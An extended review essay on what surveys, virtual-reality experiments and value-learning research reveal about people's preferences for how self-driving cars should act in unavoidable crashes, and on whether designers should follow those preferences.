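| Moral Machine dilemmas | weak preference for women | strong preference for the young |
| Moral Machine sliders | equal treatment most common | strong preference for the young |
| Option to "treat equally" | 97.9% choose it | 77.3% choose it |
| Option to ignore personal features | 92.6% choose it | 61.1% choose it |
| Option with a specific impartial rule | 89.5% choose it | 41.2% choose it |

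Support for ignoring age falls by almost half as the option becomes more concrete, while support for ignoring gender hardly changes with the wording. In the last row, most people save the child. Some of this may be due to differences in sample size and recruitment, but many people who like the idea of equal treatment are probably reluctant to let a child die because of a coin toss. Several methods find a wish to spare the young, but its strength depends heavily on how researchers ask.

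### Asking the same person again

All these surveys asked each person their questions only once. If someone would answer differently tomorrow, a single answer is weak evidence of what she prefers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's answers change, using a different moral choice about which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order.

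Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers to controversial questions around 10 to 18 per cent of the time, but gave their usual answer more than 99 per cent of the time on questions where nearly everyone agreed. In the larger of their two studies, the rates for the three controversial questions were between 12 and 14 per cent, and only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer.

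Haste does not seem to explain why people sometimes departed from their usual choice, since they took longer over those answers, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one of the questions. They also changed their minds more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the logistic rule predicts.

Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80 to 83 per cent of pairs, compared with 73 to 78 per cent for models of two different people. So a model of someone's answers in one session predicts her answers in another only slightly better than a model of a stranger does. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person is due to the small number of answers per session, because even models of an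 artificial respondent whose preferences never changed agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs.

Both studies were about kidney allocation rather than driving, and both lost many participants before the end. The nearest evidence for crashes comes from work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong on trolley-type dilemmas, where 8 to 20 per cent of people changed their answer about whether someone should sacrifice a few to save many.

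Error rates like these do little harm to an average over millions of people. If 70 per cent of a population favours one option and everyone gives the wrong answer 13 per cent of the time, a survey will still show a majority of about 65 per cent in favour. The errors do more harm to a system that tries to model each voter from 13 answers, since she might not repeat one or two of them.

A model that assumes the wrong decision process makes errors that collecting more answers cannot fix. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which an artificial respondent decided by a short series of yes-or-no tests, while the computer assumed that she added up weights. Even the best set of weights made many wrong predictions. A Moral Machine visitor who first checks who is crossing legally, and counts lives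 only if that doesn't settle it, would pose the same problem.

### When nobody knows who will be hit

A real car would have to estimate how likely each collision is. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, asked 1,638 people in two studies what a car should do when these probabilities are known and when they are not. In the first study, as described by Kahl (2021) in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, a car that brakes in its lane has a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. If it swerves, it misses the pedestrian but has either a 50 per cent or an unknown chance of hitting a bystander.

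When both risks were 50 per cent, the expected number of deaths was the same either way, yet people preferred the car to stay in its lane. When the bystander's risk was unknown, they wanted an automated vehicle to stay in its lane even if it had an 80 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian. They did not expect the same of human drivers. Someone who treats an unknown risk as an even chance, and cares only about expected deaths, would swerve at 80 per cent. Respondents may have assumed a higher risk to the bystander, or they may have objected to endangering someone who was safe until the car turned. The weak preference for staying on course in the Moral Machine seems to become much stronger when the result of swerving is uncertain.

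In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) studied a situation that was not an emergency. They asked 1,807 people in Germany where an automated vehicle should drive between two other road users. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and the risk grew as the car got closer to either road user. The risk of a collision was lowest in the middle of the gap. On average, people moved the car away from the road user with more passengers, which slightly raised the chance of a crash but made it more likely that a crash would kill fewer people.

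They did much the same when they imagined themselves in the automated vehicle, although this meant a higher risk of dying. Krügel and Uhl conclude that the social dilemma may be less serious for small risks than for certain death.

If the chance of hitting a neighbour falls by a constant proportion with each step away, the position that minimises expected deaths is offset from the middle in proportion to ln(N₁/N₂), where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers who would die in a crash on each side. With five people on one side, one on the other and nobody in the automated vehicle, this is ln 5, or about 1.6. Putting the respondent on board adds one death to each side, which gives ln(6/2), or about 1.1. So a person who counts her own life the same as anyone else's should move about a third less far when she is in the car. In the survey, the tendency to move was 13 per cent weaker with the respondent on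 board, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out either a reduction of a third or no difference.

The survey is good evidence that people do not insist on the least possible risk to themselves. But it didn't ask which car they would buy, and being generous required little sacrifice when a crash was so unlikely, so its results are compatible with what Bonnefon and colleagues found. Fewer than half of the 4,104 people who started the survey passed the two comprehension questions, so although the sample was representative at the start, it may not have been by the end.

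### Human drivers and automated vehicles

If people want the same behaviour from a car as from a driver, research on one can inform the other. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, showed 184 people dilemmas in virtual reality, half with a human driver and half with a self-driving car. Participants watched both possible outcomes and chose the more acceptable one. Whether a human or a computer was driving made no significant difference to their choices in any scenario. In Bonnefon and colleagues' fifth survey, people similarly rated self-sacrifice as about equally moral for a driver and for an algorithm. Respondents were more willing to have the law require it of the algorithm, but on average they opposed requiring it of either.

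A second study by Kallioinen and colleagues, with 368 people online, varied the number of lives at risk. People seemed to want automated vehicles to minimise deaths more readily than human drivers. When swerving meant hitting a freight train, observers found it clearly more acceptable for a self-driving car to sacrifice its occupant once there were two pedestrians ahead instead of one, but for a human driver this happened only once there were four. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, because the difference appeared only in particular combinations of viewpoint and numbers of lives at risk, and there was no overall difference between human drivers and self-driving cars.

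It also seems to conflict with Meder and colleagues' finding that people want automated vehicles to swerve less than human drivers do. Both findings can be true if people trust a car to swerve when it is sure to save lives but want it to stay in its lane when the benefit is uncertain. No experiment has tested both conditions on the same people.

People have preferred saving more lives under every method researchers have tried so far. They express this preference in forced choices, on sliders and when they could choose equal treatment instead, and they act on it in virtual cars if they have a few seconds and a clear view. They have also preferred saving humans over animals wherever researchers have asked. Both preferences are about what a car should do in general, though, and the first weakens considerably when people think about the car they would buy for themselves.

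## Can choice data separate what people want from their mistakes?

To learn a person's values from her choices, an analyst has to work out which parts of her behaviour were mistakes, but very different answers can fit the same choices.

### One set of choices, several explanations

In the virtual-reality study by Sütfeld and colleagues, the fitted values with 4 seconds to choose were 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man, which gives the boy a 65.5 per cent chance of survival in a choice between them. With 1 second, the fitted values covered half as wide a range. If both values halved, the difference between them would fall from 0.64 to 0.32, and the boy would survive 57.9 per cent of the time.

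Suppose instead that hurry left people's values unchanged and halved b, the reliability parameter in the logistic rule. The rule multiplies the difference in value by b, and 0.5 × 0.64 is also 0.32, so the boy again survives 57.9 per cent of the time. Because the rule uses only the product of b and the difference in value, the two explanations give the same probabilities for every other pair of obstacles too, and more choices of this kind could never distinguish them. Sütfeld and colleagues in effect set b to 1 in both conditions, so any loss of reliability had to appear in their results as a change in values.

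This ambiguity is often harmless. Halving every value changes neither the ranking of the obstacles nor the best choice between any two gambles. The ambiguity matters when someone compares values across conditions or people, as a designer does when averaging the values of many voters.

A further possibility is that hurried people had more lapses, which are responses that do not depend on the options at all. People with 1 second hit an obstacle beside an empty lane 12 per cent of the time. Random responses would hit it half the time, so if all these hits were lapses, about 24 per cent of responses were random. If the other 76 per cent followed the 4-second values, the boy's chance of survival was 0.76 × 65.5 + 0.24 × 50, or about 62 per cent. (People with 4 seconds had some lapses too, but correcting for them changes the result by less than a point.)

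Lapses have a different effect from halved values when people's preferences are strong:

| Difference in value | Spared with 4 s | Values or b halved | 24% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 (boy and man) | 65.5% | 57.9% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 78.9% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 87.8% |

If people lapse 24 per cent of the time, they cannot spare anyone more than 88 per cent of the time, however much they care, whereas they can if their values are halved. An analyst with enough lopsided pairs could therefore separate lapses from the other two explanations. The boy and the man alone would be a poor test, because reliably distinguishing 58 per cent from 62 per cent would take about 1,200 trials. The study had 909 trials in each condition, spread over 153 pairs.

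The empty-lane trials help only because Sütfeld and colleagues assumed that nobody wants to hit an obstacle when the lane beside it is clear, so they counted every such hit as a wrong key press. This assumption is safe when the obstacle is a child but a little less safe when it is an object, since someone in a virtual car might hit it to see what happens. Without any assumption about values, the key presses can't rule out the absurd reading that the 12 per cent reflects a genuine wish to hit things, which people act on only when hurried.

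### Why more data does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her skill, biases and blunders. Her policy π is a complete list of what she does in each situation, and a pair (p, R) explains it if p(R) = π. The proof assumes that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

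Their first result is that her behaviour rules out no reward function. The proof takes one line. A planner that produces her policy π from every reward function explains her behaviour perfectly, whichever reward function it is paired with. A machine that acts for her on this evidence therefore has no guarantee of doing well. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

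When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations have very short programs:

| Explanation | What she values | How she decides |
|---|---|---|
| No values | nothing | does whatever π lists |
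| Perfect success | doing exactly what π lists | always picks the highest value |
| Perfect failure | doing anything except what π lists | always picks the lowest value |

To write a program for any of these, one takes a program for π and adds a few lines. A program for the sensible explanation cannot be much shorter than a program for π, because running the sensible planner on the sensible values produces π. Therefore

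K(absurd pair) ≤ K(π) + c₁ ≤ K(sensible pair) + c₁ + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are small in any reasonable programming language. The absurd explanations are always close to the shortest possible.

Another explanation is about as simple as the sensible one and predicts the same behaviour. It reverses the sign of every value and has the planner seek low values instead of high ones. With values of −2.76 for the boy and −2.12 for the man, and b set to −1, people still spare the boy 65.5 per cent of the time, but those choices now count as mistakes because people would rather kill him.

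Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation of a person's choices is longer than the absurd ones. This is the weakest step in their argument, and they need it because the inequality shows only that simplicity cannot favour the sensible explanation by much. Under the usual version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so an advantage of only ten bits would make the sensible explanation about 1,000 times as probable. A sensible account of a person has to include many details about her biases, such as how far an irrelevant figure shifts the price she will pay for chocolate and why it shifts the price of wine less. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as irrational. Both points make the claim plausible, but nobody has written out the sensible explanation and measured its length.

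People infer each other's wishes every day and often agree, even if behaviour alone cannot separate wishes from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others value and how they go wrong, and that these assumptions cannot have been learned from behaviour alone. One such assumption is that nobody wants to hit an obstacle beside an empty lane. The theorem still allows values to be inferred from choices, but every such inference depends on an assumption that the choices cannot test.

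Evidence about how a person reached her decision can reduce the number of assumptions an analyst must make. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls her opponent Bob's bet. She may want his money or want to flatter him by letting him win. If she worked out her chances from the cards and called because they were good, she wanted the money. If she judged from Bob's confidence that he had the better hand, and called for that reason, she wanted him to win. A recording of a driver's eye movements is evidence of this kind. If she never looked towards a pedestrian, the analyst can infer little from her steering about how she values him. If she did look, the analyst must still assume something about whether she recognised what she saw.

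### Modelling the mistakes

The most direct approach is to list the kinds of mistakes people make and build them into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for temptation and false beliefs. In its simulation, a walker chooses between a vegetarian cafe and a doughnut shop. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience, so doughnuts become more tempting as she approaches the shop. A walker who does not foresee this may set out for the cafe but give in when she passes the doughnut shop.

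In one example, the walker eats doughnuts on two trips out of three. A model without temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the other trip as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues puts the probability that she prefers the cafe at 0.59. That is barely better than even, as expected from only three trips, but it reverses the conclusion. In a separate test, 120 people rated explanations of similar walks after seeing signs that the walker liked the cafe. They also gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it.

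In a crash dilemma, a false belief is more likely than temptation. Suppose that hurried people kept the same values and the same b, but mistook the boy for the man and the man for the boy in 24 per cent of trials. They would spare the boy in 0.76 × 65.5 + 0.24 × 34.5, or 58 per cent, of trials. Halving their values would give the same result. An experimenter could check for such mistakes by asking people after each trial whom they saw in each lane, provided they remember accurately.

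This approach depends on having the right list of mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A researcher whose model includes temptation but not bad estimates might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night. In the same way, a researcher whose model of hurried drivers includes lapses but not misperception would attribute some choices caused by misperception to the drivers' values.

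Mistakes can make values easier to infer if the model of the mistakes is right. A perfectly reliable person who values a boy at 2.76 spares him over a man every time, whether she values the man at 2.12 or at 0. A noisy person with the same values and b = 1 spares the boy 65.5 per cent of the time if she values the man at 2.12 and 94 per cent if she values him at 0, so her choices show how strong her preference is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some situations a noisy-rational person's choice probabilities reveal her values completely, while a perfectly rational person's choices reveal nothing.

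Chan and colleagues measured this effect for short-sighted planning in a driving simulation. The simulated driver had one of four sets of values, and an observer needed 1.39 units of information to identify which. A driver who planned seven steps ahead supplied 0.004 units, and one who planned three steps ahead supplied 0.70. The observer knew how far ahead each driver planned. In other simulations, they found that knowing the type of bias was often enough, even without knowing its exact strength.

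This doesn't mean an experimenter should hurry people to learn their values. If hurry halves b, the experimenter needs about 310 trials instead of about 80 to show that people prefer to spare the boy at all, and must also find out what b is. Chan and colleagues give a good reason for testing only simulated people. Nobody knows a real person's true values, so nobody can check directly whether a method has found them.

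### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data, without specifying the biases in advance. They simulated walkers on grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some walkers were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation and some misjudged the risk of slipping off course. A neural network inferred how each type of walker planned and what each walker wanted. Shah and colleagues scored the inferred values by calculating how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing them.

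Shah and colleagues had to assume that a walker plans in the same way on every grid. The theorem shows that this is not enough, so they also tried two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the network 7,000 examples with known rewards. In the other, they started it as a nearly perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the behaviour. Averaged over all types of walker, acting on the inferred values earned 89.5 per cent of the possible reward with the known examples and 86.4 per cent with the nearly perfect start. When they trained the same kind of network to treat everyone as noisy-rational, the figure was 79.7 per cent.

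Without either assumption, it fell to 2.6 per cent. Yet the network predicted actions better, getting 72.4 per cent right for a perfectly rational walker on new grids, compared with 63.6 per cent when it began as a nearly perfect planner. A model can therefore predict behaviour well even when its estimate of what people want is almost entirely wrong. The virtual-reality models' 92 per cent accuracy is good evidence that they predict lane choices, but weak evidence that their fitted numbers measure what people value.

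The more flexible method did worse when the walker really was rational. The network that learned from known examples recovered values worth 86.9 per cent of the possible reward, compared with 98.1 per cent for an exact model of rational planning. Better networks might close this gap, but they would need the same assumptions.

Like the grids with known rewards, the empty-lane trials let an analyst learn how hurried people go wrong and then correct the choices between a boy and a man. This works if people make the same mistakes in both kinds of trial. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. It also probably takes longer to tell a boy from a man than to notice an empty lane. If so, the lapse rate of 24 per cent understates how often hurried people got the harder choice wrong.

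More recently, researchers have tried to learn a particular person's limits as she acts. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More Than Irrational*, simulate someone who must look at an object in one room of a maze, remember it and walk to the matching exit. At each step, she has a fixed chance of forgetting each sighting of the object. If that chance is 40 per cent, she takes extra looks before leaving, and if it is 70 per cent, she goes back to check. If she always forgets at once, she guesses without looking. Their method uses at most 100 steps to estimate accurately how forgetful she is.

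Zhu and colleagues know what the walker wants, the maze and the type of forgetting, and they infer her limits, which is the reverse of the driver's problem. A driver in an emergency makes only one or two movements, far too few for this method, but an observer could estimate the driver's limits from months of ordinary driving. The estimate would help only if those limits are the same in a crash. A driver who always notices pedestrians at a crossing may still miss one while a truck is coming towards her.

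People's beliefs about a car can affect their judgements in a similar way. Developers often train software on people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these judgements depend on how capable people think the software is. Some people first saw the car drive well, and others saw it drift across lanes and crash. They then compared pairs of simulated driving videos, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

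In a study by Dandekar and colleagues, people who had watched a video of a crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had watched a different video (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. A third group, who saw neither video, did not differ significantly from either of the others. Each group had 46 people after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks, and they analysed only answers given with extreme confidence, so the size of the effect in general is uncertain.

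The result still suggests that some answers about crashes may reflect people's beliefs about what the vehicle can do. In the survey by Meder and colleagues, people wanted an automated vehicle to stay in its lane more than they wanted a human driver to. Some of them may have doubted that the vehicle could swerve safely. An analyst who ignored this doubt would underestimate how much they cared about the pedestrian ahead. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people representative recordings of what the software can do. They warn that hand-picked clips would manipulate people's answers instead of correcting their beliefs.

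### Choices that economists set aside

Economists face the same problem when they try to judge what is good for a consumer whose choices conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a rule that requires no theory of what lies behind her choices. Option x is unambiguously chosen over option y if she never picks y when x is available. If she sometimes picks each, the rule does not rank them. They prove that, under weak assumptions, the resulting ranking never forms a cycle, even when the choices themselves are inconsistent.

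Applied strictly, the rule identifies almost no preferences from hurried choices. If someone has hit an obstacle even once when the lane beside it was empty, they don't count as unambiguously choosing a clear road over a collision. A few people hit the obstacle in this situation even with 4 seconds to decide.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore let an analyst first set aside some choices, such as those a person made while confused or manipulated. They also separate the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that affect her choice but should not matter to someone choosing for her. They count a feature as an ancillary condition if it belongs to the act of choosing rather than to the experience of the outcome. By this test, a one-second limit is an ancillary condition, because it makes no difference to the boy whether the driver had 1 second or 4. An engineer who programs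 a car in advance does not share the driver's limit.

If people choose differently with 1 second than with 4, the analyst can either accept that their choices give no clear guidance or set one group of choices aside. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar case, in which someone picks y over x beforehand but x over y when the moment comes. One could argue for the earlier choice because it was free of temptation, or for the later one because only it took full account of the pleasure. They conclude that an analyst cannot decide between these arguments from patterns of choice alone.

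In the empty-lane trials, hurried people often failed to do something that nearly everyone wants to do, so their crash choices in the same condition are less reliable too. This outside evidence is a good reason to give one-second choices less weight, but it does not show that the four-second choices are correct.

### Whether a true preference lies underneath

Many behavioural economists go further than Bernheim and Rangel by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this inner agent thinks, and there may be no such agent whose preferences an economist could recover.

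The main example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who already had a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Both groups faced the same choice between leaving with a mug and leaving with money, so the difference seems irrational, but it does not show that one figure is the students' true valuation and the other a mistake.

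Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. Some energy suppliers sell exactly the same product at different prices, and a customer who pays more than necessary has made a mistake. The suppliers can be ranked by price, and that ranking does not depend on her psychology.

In the virtual-reality study, hitting an obstacle beside an empty lane is like overpaying for energy, because one outcome is plainly worse. Choosing between a boy and a man is more like valuing a mug. An analyst can estimate the lapse rate, correct for it and arrive at the 65.5 per cent observed when people had 4 seconds. But 4 seconds is also an arbitrary limit, and there is no outside standard for judging whether 65.5 per cent is right.

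*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a later paper, defends reconstructing preferences without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. For example, someone whose preferences run in a circle has reason to change one of them, whether or not a perfect reasoner exists inside her. This answers part of the objection, but consistency alone doesn't determine which preference she should change, and it doesn't apply to a single choice between a boy and a man.

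Dandekar and colleagues cite a more radical explanation from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who describe how people can construct preferences while answering questions about them. If so, an experimenter who asks about a boy and a man may not be measuring a preference that already exists.

The Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambling, suggests that even people with plenty of time can lack settled preferences. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. No expected-utility agent could have both preferences, because the second pair of options is just the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 removed from each. According to Armstrong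 and Mindermann, Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which answers were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

The virtual-reality study may contain an example. With 4 seconds to decide, the fitted values were 2.12 for a man and 1.79 for a woman. These values predict that people would sacrifice the man in 42 per cent of direct comparisons, but they did so in four of the five that occurred. Seeing a man beside a woman may have made people think about gender, which seeing either beside a dog did not. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to give a socially acceptable answer. But if the model is right, chance alone would produce at least four out of five about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence.

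A larger experiment could distinguish mistakes from preferences that people construct when asked. If people have a settled preference but misjudge or press the wrong key when hurried, their answers should become more alike as they get more time, however the experimenter presents the choice. If they construct the preference on the spot, the wording and the other options should keep changing their answers even when they have a minute to think. Surveys without a time limit show that support for saving more lives hardly depends on the method, while support for ignoring age depends on it heavily. A better model of hurried mistakes may therefore confirm that drivers want to hit fewer people, but it is less likely to find the true odds of sparing a boy over a man, because many people may have no fixed preference between the two.

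## Should a car follow snap judgements, considered judgements or neither?

Even if researchers could correct for a hurried driver's mistakes and work out exactly how the driver values a boy, a man and a deer, a car's designers would still have to decide whether to use those values. They could instead use what people say after long thought, or set opinion aside and start from a moral theory or a plain safety rule. The 2017 virtual-reality study of lane choices led to a short published exchange about this question.

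### Measuring judgement in context

Sütfeld and colleagues put people in a virtual car instead of giving them a questionnaire, citing evidence that moral intuitions change with context. They concluded that cars should distribute harm in a crash according to judgements that people make in a similar context. People may judge differently in a virtual car than at a desk, and the virtual car seems closer to a real crash.

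The philosopher Geoff Keeling (2017) made two objections in a commentary on the study. One is that right and wrong may stay the same across contexts even if people's judgements change, just as distances stay the same when people misjudge them in fog. Keeling reads the study as relying on particularism, the view that no set of general principles settles what is right in every case, and he doubts that data about intuitions can establish it. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), in *Response*, answer that they never needed particularism, because they claimed only that anyone who wants to learn how people judge a situation should measure those judgements in a similar setting. That is a good defence of the experiment, but it doesn't settle what a car should do.

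Keeling also objects that facts about what people do in virtual crashes don't settle what a car ought to do, unless the right action in a crash is whatever people's snap judgements favour, which he sees no reason to believe. He argues that critical thinking breaks down under the pressure of a collision, so nobody can reasonably expect an informed moral judgement from a driver who is about to crash. We can expect better of designers, who work without that pressure. He would have them begin with one of the best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism (which asks whether the people affected could reasonably reject a principle). Even a car that learns from experience would need a good starting point. He adds that for ordinary decisions under risk, engineers would start from expected utility theory, not from human habits.

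Sütfeld and colleagues reply that the choices people made with 4 seconds were too consistent to reflect a breakdown of critical thinking, and that the 1-second choices were qualitatively similar. But people can be consistent without thinking critically, for example by braking for anything in the road. Most of the agreement in the study came from broad distinctions, such as sparing people over animals. Four seconds is also a long time in an emergency. With 1 second, people sometimes hit an obstacle although the next lane was empty, which looks like some kind of breakdown, even if not one of moral thinking.

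The rest of their reply is more persuasive. They never meant cars to copy people without reflection, and a designer can change the fitted values. A designer who thinks age should not count can give a boy and a man the same value, and the model will then spare each half the time in a choice between them, while still favouring both over a deer. Sütfeld and colleagues also want the data to inform moral theories. Data could help people choose between conflicting theories, supply numbers where a theory gives only a direction, and draw attention to things theories neglect, such as animals.

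They also use Keeling's suggestion against him. Philosophers don't agree on which theory is best, and utilitarianism would have a car hit a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the first is more likely to survive. This would punish people for protecting themselves. However, the example is a stronger objection to a utilitarian driver than to a utilitarian designer. A driver's choice affects one crash, but if every car followed that rule, helmets would become more dangerous to wear, and the designer would have to count the deaths of cyclists who stopped wearing them.

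By the end of the exchange, both sides base the car's choices on something other than the data. The values for the boy and the man came from the experiment, but the decision to make those values equal has to come from outside it.

### Deciding in advance

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, contrast the positions of designers and drivers. They imagine an automated vehicle with five passengers. A truck swerves into its lane, and the vehicle can escape only by mounting a pavement where an elderly man is walking. A human driver would have to decide alone and on the spot. For the automated vehicle, people make the morally important decision much earlier, when they plan how it should respond to situations of this kind. Engineers, lawyers, ethicists, manufacturers and ordinary citizens can all take part, and they can consider anything they think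 relevant. Nyholm and Smids add that different principles may suit the two cases. Minimising expected deaths may be a fair standard for a plan but too harsh for judging a driver who had a second to act.

This difference matters because bounded rationality excuses a driver without justifying what she did. It means she isn't to blame, not that her act was right. People who forgive a driver for swerving and killing a pedestrian usually accept that she had no time to do better, without accepting that pedestrians should die in such cases. An engineer who programs a car to swerve the same way doesn't have her excuse. The philosopher Patrick Lin, quoted in *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018), says that programmers have time to get it right "and therefore bear more responsibility for bad outcomes".

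Designers have plenty of time to deliberate, but their knowledge is still limited. According to Roff, the software in an automated vehicle never knows the exact state of the road. It keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities as new sensor readings arrive, and picks actions for their expected long-run reward. It makes many small decisions in sequence, so there is no single choice that an engineer could foresee and settle in advance.

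A designer who could not foresee a particular crash is partly excused for what the car did in it, but she has much less excuse for failing to plan for crashes she can't foresee. For example, she can make the car slow down wherever its view is poor. Slowing from 50 km/h to 30 km/h cuts the braking distance by almost two-thirds. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) cites the philosopher Allen Wood, who thinks that the only real moral question in many trolley cases is how anyone let the situation arise. A designer can help prevent such situations in advance, when a driver with one second left no longer can.

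A car might still have reason to follow a driver's reflex if the reflex contained some skill. Braking first is a decent rule for someone with human eyes and reaction times, but designers can test whether it also suits a car without relying on what drivers do.

People may also learn something in the moment that they miss at a desk, as Sütfeld and colleagues' appeal to context roughly suggests. But the virtual car combined a vivid view of the people at risk with a shortage of time. People may well learn something from the vivid view that a text leaves out. The shortage of time matters for human drivers because they have to decide within it. An automated vehicle may also have only a fraction of a second, but it uses that time to carry out a policy that people chose at leisure. To match the context of that choice, an experimenter should therefore keep the headset and drop the time limit. The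 2019 comparison of methods suggests that this would lose little, since the headset hardly changed people's choices, while a tight time limit weakened some of their preferences by about a third.

### Can a car be in such a dilemma?

Some researchers think this whole discussion is irrelevant. De Freitas and colleagues (2020), in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, argue that engineers and policymakers should not rely on the dilemmas because they are too contrived to be of practical use and are an inappropriate method for making decisions about safety.

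One reason for doubt is that a car may lack the control to choose. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) reports the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to get into a dilemma, while a faster car has too little control to choose. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) goes further, arguing that the best emergency stop is the optimal response in every such case.

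Simple physics partly supports them. At 50 km/h, a car that can't stop in time usually can't swerve in time either, because both take about the same distance. At 100 km/h, a swerve takes about 25 metres and a stop about 48. If something appears 25 to 48 metres ahead, the car can avoid it only by swerving, and there is a dilemma if someone is standing in the only way out. This is possible but unusual, because the car covers those 23 metres in about 0.8 seconds and few people walk along such fast roads.

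A second reason is that the car has too little information. In the truck example, Nyholm and Smids point out that it can't reliably determine the truck's weight, the grip of the road, or whether the truck driver will steer back or the pedestrian will step aside. These uncertainties can change which choice is better. Suppose that swerving saves all five passengers but has an 80 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian. If staying in the lane is certain to kill all five, swerving saves 4.2 lives on average. But if the truck has an even chance of pulling back, and each passenger has a 30 per cent chance of dying in a collision, staying in the lane leads to 0.5 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.75 expected deaths, slightly fewer than the 0.8 from swerving.

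Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, adds an engineer's view. Current systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and they sometimes miscount people. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, so a car may put them at greater risk even if its designers want to protect them. A car that swerves may endanger people it hasn't detected, and one that leaves the road may slide, roll over or hit something else. Hölzer concludes that cars should brake by default until they can manage these uncertainties. (He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, which he discloses. A braking rule would presumably also be easier for a manufacturer to build and defend.)

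His argument is convincing for present technology, and it makes most of the Moral Machine's questions irrelevant to today's cars. But braking in the lane is also an answer to the dilemma. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, note that a car will react in some way to an unavoidable crash, whether its programmers planned the reaction or it follows from the car's general controls. A car that always brakes in its lane will sometimes hit five people when it could have hit one. Uncertainty is a good reason to accept this today, but it will become a weaker one as sensors improve, and designers will then need a view on how much the number of people hit should matter.

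### What dilemmas can still teach

Keeling is willing to assume that automated vehicles will never meet a trolley case. He compares these cases to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that doesn't exist but still helps physicists understand real ones. Trolley cases vary one property of an act while holding others fixed, which can show whether that property matters morally.

Keeling's own example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated vehicle could accelerate into him, killing him but saving the crowd, or it could brake and let him hit the crowd. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to kill him. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, so the difference between killing and letting die must also matter. He uses this case to criticise an early draft by De Freitas and colleagues, who wrote that the main safety goal of any driver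 is to avoid harm. But Keeling treats "main" as "only". De Freitas and colleagues could accept his verdict on the motorcyclist and still think that engineers should spend nearly all their time on avoiding harm.

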